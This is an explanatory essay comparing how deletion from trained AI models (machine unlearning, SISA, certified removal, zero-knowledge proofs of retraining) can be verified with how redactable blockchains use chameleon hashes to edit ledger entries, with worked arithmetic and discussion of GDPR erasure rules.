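# Verifying that knowledge has been deleted from AI models, compared with redactable ledgers

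## Deleting information from a model and from a ledger

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. A redactable ledger is a blockchain or similar shared record designed to allow controlled changes to old entries. The two subjects developed separately, but in both, someone asks for a deletion from a system that makes deletion hard, and someone else may want to check that it happened.

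A company that runs a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, might receive two requests. A former hospital patient has found that the training data included a page with her diagnosis, and she wants it removed. The company's safety team wants the next version of the model to lack dangerous biological knowledge, roughly the kind that would help someone turn a pathogen into a weapon. People call both requests deletion, but the word fits the patient's request much better.

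### What training leaves in the weights

A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, and together they determine what the model outputs for a given input. The training program takes a small batch of examples, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, works out for each weight which direction of change would have reduced the error, and moves every weight a little that way. Then it takes the next batch. In the simplest version, one step is

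w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), B(t))

where w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, B(t) for the batch, g for the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and η for a small number that sets the size of the step.

Deleting the patient's page from the company's disks changes none of these numbers. The company also can't look up the training step that used the page and subtract it, because every later step started from weights the page had already shifted. The page therefore affected all the later changes to the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, gives the example of a facial recognition system, where removing a user's stored records doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

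Most of what a useful model learns is generalisation, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), but models also memorise some of their training data exactly or nearly so. A page that appeared once among billions may have left nothing that anyone could recover, though the company cannot assume this.

### Exact unlearning, approximate unlearning and suppression

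The plainest remedy is to train again without the page. Call the original dataset D, the part to forget D_f, and the rest D_r. Xue and colleagues define exact unlearning by the condition

w′ ~ A(D_r)

which means that the weights after unlearning, w′, must have the same probability distribution as weights that come from running the training algorithm A on the retained data alone. The definition refers to a distribution because training involves chance. The order of the examples, for instance, is usually random, and two runs on the same data can give noticeably different models.

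Retraining a model takes a lot of computation. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) cites Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and which took about 1.7 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's A100 chips to train. A provider could collect many people's deletion requests and retrain once for all of them, but it would have to retrain again for each new batch.

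Some methods keep the guarantee but cost less. The best known, SISA (for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), splits the training data into separate shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their outputs. A deletion then affects only one shard. With twenty equal shards, the provider would retrain one small model on about a twentieth of the data. Bogen and colleagues point out that providers can't add this structure to an existing model, and that even these cheaper methods are expensive at the scale of generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like).

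Approximate unlearning adjusts a model's existing weights to resemble those of a model that never saw the data. One family of methods adds calibrated random noise during the updates, so that no single record can have moved the weights far. Another uses the curvature of the error around the current weights to estimate where training would have settled without the deleted data, then moves the weights there. Some of these methods have proofs that the result is close, in a defined mathematical sense, to a retrained model, but the proofs rest on assumptions that practical systems do not always meet. Researchers developed nearly all of the methods for models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and it is doubtful how far they carry over to language models.

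In suppression, the provider leaves the patient's page in the training data and tries to make the model less likely to repeat it. The provider might train the existing model further to avoid the subject, or put a filter between the model and the user. Bogen and colleagues find that most methods called unlearning in generative AI do this, and doubt that the term is accurate. The distinction between suppression and unlearning is not sharp, though. Xue and colleagues count a method as approximate unlearning if the resulting model merely behaves like a retrained one on inputs related to the deleted data, even where the weights differ. A verifier who sees only outputs may be unable to tell such a model from one that still holds the page but seldom reproduces it. If the provider uses a filter, the operator may also need to keep the patient's diagnosis on file so that the filter can recognise it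 in an output.

### Why a ledger resists deletion

A ledger stores its records in plain form, but deleting one is difficult because the records are linked. *Can Blockchains and Data Privacy Laws be Reconciled?* (Stach, Gritti and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual construction. The participants gather records into blocks and compute a hash for each block, a short value that serves as its fingerprint. Changing even one character of a block almost certainly changes its hash. Each new block contains the hash of the block before it.

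Suppose a group of hospitals keeps such a ledger and the patient's diagnosis is in block 1. The hash values below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Block | Records | Hash of the previous block, as stored | Hash of this block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient's diagnosis and others | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | Later records | 3f9a | c07d |
| 3 | Later records still | c07d | 81e2 |

One hospital now blanks out the diagnosis. Block 1 hashes to a new value, say b55c, but block 2 still stores 3f9a, and any computer that checks the chain finds the mismatch. The hospital can repair that link by writing b55c into block 2, but then block 2's own hash is no longer c07d, and the link from block 3 breaks. The hospital would have to rewrite every later block and then persuade the other participants, who all hold the old version, to accept the new one.

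Stach and colleagues conclude that only the last block can be deleted without damaging the chain, and that even this block must be deleted whole, along with other people's records. In *Redactable Blockchains*, Calandra, Bernardo and colleagues (2025) list other reasons for wanting to get around this limit, including illegal content and errors. Designers have proposed several workarounds, including the chameleon hash, which lets the holder of a secret key alter a block without changing its hash.

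Still, the patient's entry is a particular record in block 1, and anyone with a copy of the ledger can read it and confirm after an edit that it is gone. In a trained model, as Bogen and colleagues stress, nobody can identify the weights that hold one particular training example and remove only those. The training dataset does work like a database, so exact unlearning deletes the example there, before training begins. Everyone can agree on what deletion from a ledger would consist of, though it is hard to carry out, whereas for a trained model it is hard even to specify the operation, let alone check afterwards that someone performed it.

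### The right to erasure

If the patient lives in the European Union, she can invoke Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people the right to have a controller, the party responsible for processing their data, erase that data "without undue delay". The right applies on any of six grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains, or the processing was unlawful. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. The right does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archiving and research that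 erasure would seriously impair.

Article 17 does not mention trained models. Machine learning researchers commonly read it as covering them, but Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as still very much open to debate. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, took up a related question in its Opinion 28/2024. According to Slaughter and May's summary in *AI development meets GDPR*, models trained on personal data do not always count as anonymous. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* reports that the controller must demonstrate with evidence that the chance of extracting someone's data from the model is insignificant. A record of how the controller trained the model would not be enough, because the evidence has to cover what people can get out of it.

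European law has also accepted suppression in some settings. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to keep certain results about a person out of searches in the member states, but it did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. Pending amendments to the GDPR would add a similar fallback for AI. They concern special categories of data such as health records, which would include the patient's diagnosis. Under the European Commission's draft, which CED (2026) reproduces, a controller that finds such data in a training set or a model must remove it. If removal takes "disproportionate effort", the controller must instead keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. The Commission's main example of disproportionate effort, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, is having to re-engineer a model to remove data "memorised" in it. For large language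 models, the exception could easily become the norm. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the date on the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In their version, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the fallback applies where deletion is technically impossible. The amendments are not yet law, and Parliament expects to settle its position only in February 2027.

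### Personal records and hazardous knowledge

The right to erasure does not help the safety team, because dangerous biology is not anyone's personal data. More important for verification, the patient, unlike the safety team, can name a source, such as a page containing the diagnosis. Finding every copy in a huge dataset may be laborious, and it is sometimes unclear what a request covers. Bogen and colleagues ask, for example, whether a request to delete someone's photographs should include family pictures, or pictures in which the person stands in the background. But once the parties agree on a list, the company can remove those items from the dataset and retrain the model.

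The safety team has no such list. A few documents are dangerous in themselves, and Bogen and colleagues mention the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but most hazardous knowledge is not like this. A reader can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry curriculum, and removing all of high school chemistry to prevent this would make the model much less useful. The model may also combine harmless information that no single document brings together, and users can supply missing pieces in their prompts.

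The developers of CommonCanvas, an image model, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so the training data held no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. The data did include people's own photographs, some apparently from Disney theme parks, and the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse. This is one example and it concerns a cartoon, but it suggests that a model might still have knowledge of a subject after a safety team removes the obvious documents about it and retrains, even though this would be exact unlearning with respect to those documents.

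### What a verifier may want to establish

A verifier is anyone who checks the provider's claims, such as the patient, an auditor or a regulator. The verifier may want to establish that the provider ran the agreed procedure, such as retraining without the page. Whether the current model lacks the information is a separate question, as is whether another copy survives in a backup, in an older set of weights or at another company.

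Evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unproven. The provider may retrain the model exactly as agreed and still get one that outputs the patient's diagnosis, because a second page repeated it. A model may also lack the diagnosis when the provider has done nothing, because training never fixed it in the weights. Even a perfect new model does little to protect the patient if the old one is still running somewhere.

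Which claim matters depends on why someone wants the deletion. If the patient objects that nobody asked for her consent, removing her data from training may be all she is owed, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that the model's outputs may not matter in that case. If she fears exposure, she needs to know what the model can still output and what copies remain. The safety team wants the capability gone, so proof that a procedure was followed is of little use to it by itself. An old set of weights that still has the capability is as dangerous as before.

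So far this assumes that the provider is honest. In that case, the verifier is looking for mistakes, and a log of the retraining run and some sensible tests would help a lot. But a dishonest provider has a motive to fake retraining, since real retraining is expensive. It can invent the log. It can also run several tests and publish only the ones that the model passes. Xue and colleagues take this risk seriously because a model can pass one accepted check for unlearning and fail another. They also describe attacks in which a provider deliberately keeps the data's influence and still passes the verifier's check. Or the provider can hand over a clean model for inspection and serve customers the old one. Against such a provider, the verifier has to choose the tests, needs some assurance that the model tested is the one in use, and needs evidence of the procedure that the provider could not have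 made up afterwards. Some researchers propose cryptographic proofs to provide that evidence.

None of these precautions can verify that no other copies exist, because a second set of weights on another machine doesn't change the model that the verifier examines. Ledgers protect better against secret edits than against secret copies. The participants hold the chain themselves and would notice if someone altered an old block without permission. But if they all agree to erase the patient's diagnosis, none of them can show the others that it has deleted the old version.

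## The case for editing a ledger with a secret key

The hospitals in the example could not blank out the patient's diagnosis without breaking every later link in the chain. In *Redactable Blockchain*, Ateniese, Magri and colleagues (2017) proposed building the chain with chameleon hashes, which let a key holder edit a block without having to repair the later ones.

### Why edit a ledger at all

Ateniese and colleagues accept that a permanent record suits a currency but doubt that it suits the health records, contracts and files that people also want to put on blockchains. Users had already stored child sexual abuse images in Bitcoin's ledger, and anyone who runs a full Bitcoin node keeps the whole chain and so possesses whatever is in it. With only 8,000 to 10,000 such nodes at the time, the researchers feared that operators would leave rather than risk prosecution. They also describe a cheap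 attack in which someone splits an illegal file into small pieces, stores them in ordinary transactions, waits until later blocks have buried them, publishes a short program that reassembles the file, and waits for a lawsuit.

The existing remedies work badly for old records. In a hard fork, the participants switch to a new version of the chain that leaves out the unwanted record. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 after an attacker took about $40 million from a fund called the DAO, and the decision split the community. A fork can undo a block from last week, but undoing one from five years ago would invalidate every later block, and Ateniese and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the chain with similar computing power would take another five years. Telling the nodes to ignore the block leaves its contents on the chain. Encrypting records from the start protects them only until someone leaks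 the key.

The argument that a secret key saves computation is strongest for public chains like Bitcoin, where adding a block is designed to take a lot of it. A few hospitals that run a private chain could recompute five years of hashes fairly quickly, but they would have to agree again on every block after the correction. For them, the main attraction of a secret key is that it avoids this second round of agreement.

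### One edit, step by step

Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin introduced the chameleon hash in 2000. It takes data and a random number as inputs, and it has a public key and a matching secret key, called the trapdoor. Anyone can compute and check the hash with the public key. Someone with the trapdoor can also take different data and find a second random number that gives the same hash. Cryptographers call this a collision.

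In the design by Ateniese and colleagues, each block holds its records, a link to the previous block and the random number. An edit to the patient's entry goes as follows.

1. The key holder takes block 1 as it stands, with its old content, old random number and hash.
2. The key holder writes the new content, which is the same set of records with the diagnosis blanked out.
3. From these and the trapdoor, the key holder computes a new random number for which the new content has the old hash.
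4. The new content and the new random number go into block 1. The link to the previous block stays as it was.
5. The key holder sends the changed block to all the nodes. Each node checks that the hash matches and overwrites its old block.

Block 2 still stores the right value for block 1, so nobody has to change it. In Bitcoin, each block also contains a counter showing that someone did the required computation. The counter applies to the output of the chameleon hash, so it stays valid too. Bitcoin nodes normally select the longest chain, so they need one new rule to make them select the edited chain even over a longer one.

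The key holder can also remove a whole block by editing the next block so that it links to the block before the removed one.

### The arithmetic

The simplest chameleon hash uses powers of a number g modulo a large prime p, which means that only the remainder after division by p counts. The powers of g repeat after q steps, where q is also prime. The key holder picks a secret number x, the trapdoor, and publishes

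y = g^x mod p

Computing y from x is fast. Going back from y to x is the discrete logarithm problem, and for large, well-chosen p no one has published a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer. The hash of content m with random number r is

h = g^m · y^r mod p

Because y is itself a power of g, h equals g^(m + xr), so the hash depends only on the sum m + xr modulo q. To put in new content m′, the key holder needs a number r′ that keeps this sum the same:

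r′ = r + (m − m′)/x mod q

Without x, nobody can work out this correction.

Let p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and x = 3, so that y = 8. These numbers are far too small to be secure, but they make the arithmetic easy to check. Suppose the block with the diagnosis corresponds to m = 5 and its random number is r = 4. Then h is the remainder when 2^5 · 8^4 = 2^17 is divided by 23. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so 2^17 has the same remainder as 2^6 = 64, and h = 18.

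Let m′ = 1 represent the blanked version. The key holder has to divide 5 − 1 = 4 by 3 modulo 11. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 3 · 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1. This gives 4 · 4 = 16, which leaves 5, so r′ = 4 + 5 = 9. The new hash is 2^1 · 8^9 = 2^28, which again equals 2^6 and leaves 18.

| | Content m | Random number r | Hash h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5 | 4 | 18 |
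| After the edit | 1 | 9 | 18 |

In practice, m would be a short number computed from the text rather than the text itself. Calandra and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which an ordinary hash reduces content of any length to such a number and the chameleon hash then takes that number as input.

### How one edit gives away the key

Suppose a node keeps the old version of block 1 and then receives the new one. Its operator knows that both versions have the same hash, so 5 + 4x and 1 + 9x must be equal modulo 11. The only unknown is x:

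x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r) mod q

Here that is 4/5 modulo 11. Dividing by 5 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 9, which gives 36, or 3 modulo 11. This is the trapdoor. The operator found it without solving a discrete logarithm and can now edit any block. For example, if another block has content 7, random number 2 and hash 4, the operator can change the content to 10 and the random number to 1 without changing the hash.

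Ateniese and de Medeiros studied this weakness in *On the Key Exposure Problem in Chameleon Hashes*, years before anyone proposed editable ledgers. It comes from the same algebra that makes the hash secure. Anyone who has a collision can compute the key x from it, so finding a collision without the key must be as hard as the discrete logarithm problem. The hash stays secure as long as the key holder never publishes a collision, but in an editable ledger the key holder sends one to every node with each edit.

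Their remedy uses two random numbers, r and s, and an ordinary hash H. The hash of m is

h = r − (y^e · g^s mod p) mod q, where e = H(m, r)

To change the content to m′, the key holder picks a fresh secret number k and computes r′ = h + (g^k mod p) mod q, then e′ = H(m′, r′), then s′ = k − e′x mod q. In the check, y^e′ · g^s′ equals g^k, and subtracting that from r′ leaves h. An observer who sees e′ and s′ has one equation with two unknowns, k and x, and each further edit uses a new k. Digital signatures hide their keys in much the same way. The security proof assumes an idealised attacker who can use only the basic operations of the number system.

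Ateniese and colleagues later gave a more general method. The key holder encrypts the random number and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted number fits the content and the hash. The nodes check the proof without seeing the number, so they cannot put it into the formula for x. By one comparison, this lengthens the value stored beside each hash from 256 bits to 4,876.

### What an attacker can do after watching edits

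Protecting the secret key x is not enough, because an attacker might forge an edit without learning it. *Bringing Order to Chaos*, by Derler, Samelin and Slamanig, compares four levels of protection. In all but the weakest, the attacker can ask the key holder for edits, study the results and then try to produce a collision alone.

| Collision resistance | What the attacker cannot do | What the definition still allows |
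|---|---|---|
| Weak | Find a collision before anyone has published one | Any edit at all, once the key holder has made one |
| Enhanced | Rewrite a block that the key holder has never edited | Rewriting an edited block again, with any content |
| Standard | Make a collision with content that was not part of an earlier edit | Making a new hash that fits two contents from earlier edits |
| Full | Fit content to a hash unless the key holder has already done so | No new forgeries of this kind |

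Ateniese and colleagues aimed for the enhanced level. Under that level's definition, once the key holder has blanked out the patient's diagnosis, another participant might still be able to write a false one in its place, and every node would find that the hash matches. Derler and his co-authors proved this by constructing an artificial example of a hash with this flaw. They leave open whether the scheme by Ateniese and colleagues meets the full level anyway. They consider the standard level workable for ledgers if every entry carries a unique tag.

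They also built a hash that reaches the full level, but it can let the key holder recover content that has been edited out. The hash is an encryption of the content under the key holder's public key. It is stored with a zero-knowledge proof that either the hash encrypts this content or the person making the proof knows the secret key. Whoever writes the original entry proves the first part, and an editor proves the second. An edit doesn't change the hash, so it remains an encryption of the original content, and the key holder can decrypt it years later. If the ledger first reduces entries to short numbers, the key holder recovers only such a number, but can still use it to confirm a guess about the original entry. If everything in the entry except the diagnosis is known, there are few guesses to try.

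The simple discrete-logarithm hash does not have this problem. Every possible content can be paired with a random number that makes the hash 18, so no one can learn from that value alone what the block used to contain. A designer who wants to erase personal records therefore has to check what information the hash preserves, as well as how hard it is to forge.

### Who holds the key

If one party holds the trapdoor, the other participants have to trust it. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) argues that this calls into question the value of using a blockchain, since people choose blockchains to avoid depending on a trusted party. But Ateniese and colleagues argue that the editor need not run the ledger. They compare the editor to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the law on stock exchanges but does not operate them. They also expect edits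 to be rare.

This answer is reasonable for the hospitals if they distrust one another but would all accept a court or a data protection authority as editor. It does not help people who mainly fear that authority. Anyone who steals the key can rewrite any block, and if the key is lost, the ledger becomes permanent again. A large quantum computer could find the trapdoor by solving discrete logarithms. *Redactable blockchains and polynomial equations* (2026) proposes a design for private chains meant to withstand such computers, but a central authority still holds the private key.

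The participants can also split the trapdoor. Suppose three hospitals each pick a secret share, 6, 9 and 10. The shares add up to 25, which is 3 modulo 11, so x = 3. The hospitals can compute the public key y = 8 by multiplying 2^6, 2^9 and 2^10, and none of them learns x. Two hospitals that pool their shares still know nothing about x. To make an edit, all three run a joint computation that produces the new random numbers without reconstructing x. The hash by Ateniese and de Medeiros suits this well because s′ is a sum to which each hospital can contribute its part.

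With this kind of split, any one hospital can block an erasure that the law requires, or make all future edits impossible by losing its share. The usual alternative is to require only a threshold, such as any three hospitals out of five. But then any three can rewrite the record, and if they collude once to assemble x, each of them can edit alone from then on. Calandra and colleagues warn that such collusion may leave no trace of who took part. Joint computation also becomes slow in large groups. Ateniese and colleagues put the limit at perhaps 200 parties, and suggest that Bitcoin could give shares to its largest mining pools, seven of which then controlled almost 70 per cent of the computing power. They note that Bitcoin's users already trust the majority of that power to be honest. But letting a few pools rewrite old records requires more trust than letting them add new blocks. Deuber,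 Magri and Thyagarajan's *Redactable Blockchain in the Permissionless Setting* (2019) has participants vote on edits instead.

### Limiting who may edit what

Whoever holds a single trapdoor for the whole ledger can rewrite any block. Derler, Samelin and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained and Controlled Rewriting in Blockchains*, object that this lets a person edit either every block or none, and that someone who adds a record has no say in who may change it later. Their policy-based chameleon hash gives each transaction its own trapdoor. The person who adds the transaction sets a policy, such as "the data protection officer and a doctor at the treating hospital, or the regulator", and the software encrypts the trapdoor so that only people whose credentials satisfy the policy can decrypt it. The person who adds a transaction creates its trapdoor but still cannot change the transaction later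 without the right credentials.

This is a clear improvement for the patient, because an official who can correct her entry can't edit anyone else's. But *Efficient and Fine-grained Redactable Blockchain Supporting Accountability and Updating Policies* (2022) points out that a person who has obtained a trapdoor can keep editing that transaction, and that the 2019 scheme has no way to withdraw the right. A data protection officer with the trapdoor for the patient's entry could still edit it after changing jobs. *Revocable policy-based Chameleon hash* adds a way to revoke editing rights.

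When several people satisfy the same policy, it can be unclear which of them made an edit. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting*, require editors to sign their changes, so that anyone can link an altered transaction to the editor and to the committee that granted the editing right. They also consider editors who combine their rights in a device and sell it. Investigators who obtain the device can identify whose rights it contains by sending it specially prepared test messages and examining its responses. Traceability deters abuse, but it cannot undo a malicious edit or show that an editor had a good reason for a change.

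### What auditors lose

Two hospitals using an ordinary ledger can check that their entire histories match by comparing the latest hash. Chameleon hashes break this check. If one hospital misses the update to block 1, it still has the diagnosis that the others have removed, yet all their hashes agree. Calandra and colleagues list this loss of synchronisation among the limits of the approach, and also mention attacks that restore an old version after an edit. The old content and its old random number still match the hash, so nodes need another record of which version is current.

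A hospital that joins after the edit can't tell from the hash that anything changed. Ateniese and colleagues deliberately designed the chain so that its current state reveals nothing about its past, and Derler and colleagues likewise require that nobody can tell an edited object from an original. The patient may well prefer this, since a visible gap in her record would invite questions. But an auditor would want to see the change, because the edit that removed a diagnosis could also have changed the dose of a drug, and the auditor can't find that out without the old version.

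Participants present when an edit is made can compare the two versions before accepting the change, which is why Ateniese and colleagues call edits publicly auditable. This check works only once, because participants are then supposed to delete the old version. A compromise is to leave a permanent mark on every edited block. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Time Updatable Policy-Based Chameleon Hash for Traceable and Accountable Redactable Blockchain*, go further and provide proofs of redaction that anyone can check, along with a way to trace the editor. An auditor then knows that an edit took place and who made it, but the removed content has to stay unknown for the deletion to serve its purpose.

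### How far anyone has deployed it

Ateniese and colleagues built their first version on Bitcoin's software and ran it on a private test network, writing the trapdoor directly into the program for convenience. Creating blocks took barely longer than in ordinary Bitcoin, and editing one took around ten milliseconds, not counting disk access. To adopt the method, however, operators of an existing ledger would first have to rebuild every block with the new hash. Similarly, a provider can't add shards to a model it has already trained.

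Ateniese and colleagues then worked with the consulting firm Accenture on a prototype for private chains. It requires several parties to agree unanimously to an edit, and it leaves what they call a "scar" on the altered block. Derler and colleagues cite this work as "practical adoption by Accenture", but its builders call it a prototype. Accenture also holds US patents on the idea, including *Rewritable blockchain* (Ateniese, Chiaramonte and colleagues, 2018), which covers edits that leave evidence and edits that do not. In 2025, Calandra and colleagues found that many of these technologies were still at the research or prototype stage, with few real-world implementations. Huang and colleagues judge their own scheme suitable for small-scale deployment. The mathematics of chameleon hashes is well developed, but there is little experience of how key holders behave when some people ask for erasure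 and others object.

### What a valid hash shows after an edit

Suppose the patient later obtains block 1 from one of the hospitals, finds no diagnosis in it, and checks that the hash matches. If the scheme is secure, the block contains either what the hospitals first recorded or a replacement made with the trapdoor. She remembers the diagnosis, so she can conclude that someone with the power to edit replaced the original content. The edit was authorised in that sense, though a thief with the key could have made the same edit.

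The matching hash does not show that the old text is gone, because it still matches the original block with the diagnosis too. Ateniese and colleagues concede that old copies of the chain would contain the information. They say that the aim is to comply with the law, and that a node that follows the rules removes its old copies and can pass an audit. The patient's proof that the diagnosis was deleted would have to come from that audit.

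Calandra and colleagues describe a proposal that applies such a ledger to machine learning. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send in only their changes to the weights. The ledger logs these changes, and a server with the trapdoor can blank out one that turns out to be faulty or malicious. Calandra and colleagues say this preserves the model's integrity. It can, if the server catches the bad change before adding it to the shared model. If the server catches it later, the edit changes the log but not the weights. The ledger's hashes are valid in both cases.

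Trained models have no equivalent of a block's hash. A block's hash is computed directly from its records, so anyone who has the records can quickly recompute it and see whether they match. A hash of a model's weights file shows only whether two people have the same file. To connect the weights to the patient's page by recomputation, a verifier would have to repeat the training, and even a perfect match might not settle the question, since different data can sometimes produce the same weights.

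## The case for proving that the deletion procedure was run

A verifier who wants to know whether a model was trained without the patient's page could repeat the training, but that would take as much computation as the original run and require access to everyone else's data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The provider retrains the model, or applies another deletion method that both sides have agreed on, and publishes a proof that it did so. The proof convinces anyone who checks it that a specific program turned specific data into specific weights, and it reveals nothing else.

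One reason to judge a deletion by its procedure is that exact unlearning is defined by comparing two probability distributions, and a single set of weights can't confirm a claim about a distribution. Regulators already think in terms of procedure, according to *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022). It reports that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and the US Federal Trade Commission had said that complying with a deletion request means retraining the model or deleting it.

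### What the agreed method promises

Full retraining gives the strongest guarantee. SISA, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data, gives the same guarantee with less work. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which introduced SISA, requires that no information flow between these models. If they exchanged updates, as the parts of an ordinary distributed training run do, the page's influence would reach all of them.

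Within a shard, the provider adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights after each one. Suppose a shard has six slices and the patient's page is in the fifth. The provider deletes the copies it saved after slices 5 and 6, goes back to the copy from slice 4, and trains again on slice 5 without the page and then on slice 6. If the page had been in slice 1, the provider would have to retrain on the whole shard. Weng and colleagues cite speed-ups of 2.45 to 4.63 times over full retraining.

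Using more shards makes each deletion faster but leaves each model with less data to learn from. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports tests on small classifiers in which going from 5 shards to 200 on a forest-cover dataset cut the time to retrain one shard from 3.4 seconds to 0.03, but lowered accuracy from 72.0 to 70.6 per cent. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning research, concludes that later refinements have not removed this trade-off, and gives it as a reason to use approximate methods.

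Certified removal is an approximate method with a stated margin of error. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, require that nobody can distinguish the model after deletion from one that never saw the data. In the usual form of the definition, w′ stands for the weights after deletion, A(D_r) for the result of training on the retained data alone, and T for any set of possible weights:

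P(w′ in T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D_r) in T) + δ

The same inequality must hold with the two probabilities swapped. In words, deletion can make any feature of the weights at most e^ε times as likely as retraining would, plus a small allowance δ. For example, if ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, a kind of model that results from 10 per cent of retraining runs can result from at most about 11 per cent of deletion runs. If ε and δ are both zero, the deletion is exact. If ε = 5, the factor is about 148 and the guarantee means little, so a verifier who is told that a deletion is "certified" also needs to know ε and δ.

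Guo and colleagues achieve this for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Their method uses the curvature of the error to move the weights close to the values retraining would have produced, and random noise added during the original training hides the small difference that remains. The mathematics only works if the error function has a single lowest point, which is not the case for large neural networks.

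### A protocol for proving a deletion

The certificate limits a record's influence if the provider runs the algorithm, but it isn't evidence that the provider ran it. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) rules out simpler protocols before presenting one designed to supply that evidence.

Suppose a provider trains a model on 100 patients' medical records to predict who will need to return to hospital, and one patient asks it to delete her record. The provider could send her the remaining data and let her repeat the training, but matching weights would not prove that her record was left out, since other data might produce the same weights. If the provider proves only that it ran the deletion program, it might have started from a model trained on more records than it declared. Even if it also proves the training, it can still add her record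 again later.

The protocol therefore covers the model's whole history. Before any training, the provider and the patients agree on three programs, one to set the starting weights, one to train the model and one to delete records from it. All random choices come from a fixed seed, so the same inputs always give the same weights. The provider then publishes a commitment, which fixes its data and model without revealing them. The commitment consists of four hashes, one each for the model, the information the programs carry from round to round, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. The provider proves that both lists start empty and that the starting weights are the agreed ones. Otherwise it could secretly add data before the first round.

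When new records arrive, the provider trains on them, publishes new hashes and attaches a proof of training. The proof shows that running the agreed program on the new records and the previously hashed information produces the newly hashed model. It also shows that the list of deleted records hasn't changed and shares no records with the training list. Without this step, a later deletion proof would concern a model of unknown origin.

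To delete the patient's record, the provider runs the deletion program, moves the hash of her record from the training list to the deleted list, and proves that it did both correctly. The proof also shows that the deleted list has only grown.

So far the patient knows that the provider deleted something, but not that it deleted her record. Proving that a record is absent from a long list is laborious, so the provider proves that hers is on the short list of deleted records. Since the two lists share no records, hers can't be on the training list. The deleted list is a hash chain, similar to the blocks of a ledger, in which each value is a hash of the previous value and the next record. If her record is the third of five, the provider sends her the second value and the hashes of records four and five. She computes the third, fourth and fifth values and compares the last one with the published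 hash.

In April the provider can't quietly add the record again, because every later proof has to show that the lists don't overlap, and her hash can never leave the deleted list. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a provider who added it back and still produced valid proofs would have to break either the hash function or the proof system. Someone has to keep checking the later proofs, though. The patient can stop if most of the other users are honest and keep checking, or if she trusts an auditor to check for her.

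The deleted list also keeps a hash of her record permanently. If another patient deletes a record in the same round and that record comes before hers on the list, that patient receives her hash as part of the proof. Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that the hashes reveal nothing if there are too many possible records to try. But as with the ledger scheme by Derler and colleagues, someone who knows everything in her record except the diagnosis can test the few possible diagnoses against the hash.

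### What the proofs cost

To make a proof, the provider rewrites the whole calculation as equations over whole numbers, with an unknown for every intermediate value. Eisenhofer and colleagues needed about 8 million equations for their simplest model, a linear regression that learns one weight for each of ten input numbers. They trained it in three passes over 100 records, one record at a time, for a total of 300 small updates. An ordinary computer finishes that training in well under a second.

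They then proved the deletion of 10 records, using three deletion methods. The first was to retrain the model without the records. In the second, amnesiac unlearning, the provider saves every change that a record makes to the weights during training and later subtracts those changes. This leaves the record's indirect effects on later training steps in place. The third, an optimisation method, trains on the record in reverse, changing the weights so that the model's error on it rises.

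| | Retraining | Amnesiac | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the training | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 31 s |
| Checking that proof | 1 min 36 s | 1 min 37 s | 1 min 35 s |
| Proving the deletion | 4 min 58 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
| Checking that proof | 1 min 48 s | 49 s | 20 s |

The proof that her record is on the deleted list takes less than a second with any of the three. The checks are slow because of the proof system variant the researchers chose. With another variant, checking takes under a second after eight minutes of one-time preparation, but proving the training takes about 34 minutes.

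Retraining is the only exact method of the three, and its deletion proof takes the longest. Proving time also rises quickly with the size of the model. Proving the training took 9 minutes 50 seconds for a neural network with two hidden neurons, and 24 minutes 16 seconds for one with four, which has about 50 weights. For the linear model, proving time grew in proportion to the amount of data.

### Newer and larger systems

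*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the committed dataset unchanged and adds a table that holds a bit, either one or zero, for each number in the data. In every step of the retraining, the program multiplies each number by its bit, so a zero removes that number from the calculation. The patient could have only her diagnosis code removed and leave her age and blood pressure in. Later rounds combine the new table with the old one so that a zero never becomes a one again. The bits stay hidden, so other users can't see how many records the provider has deleted, and the equations keep the same form from one deletion to the next. In tests, the bits added less than 2 per cent to the number of equations.

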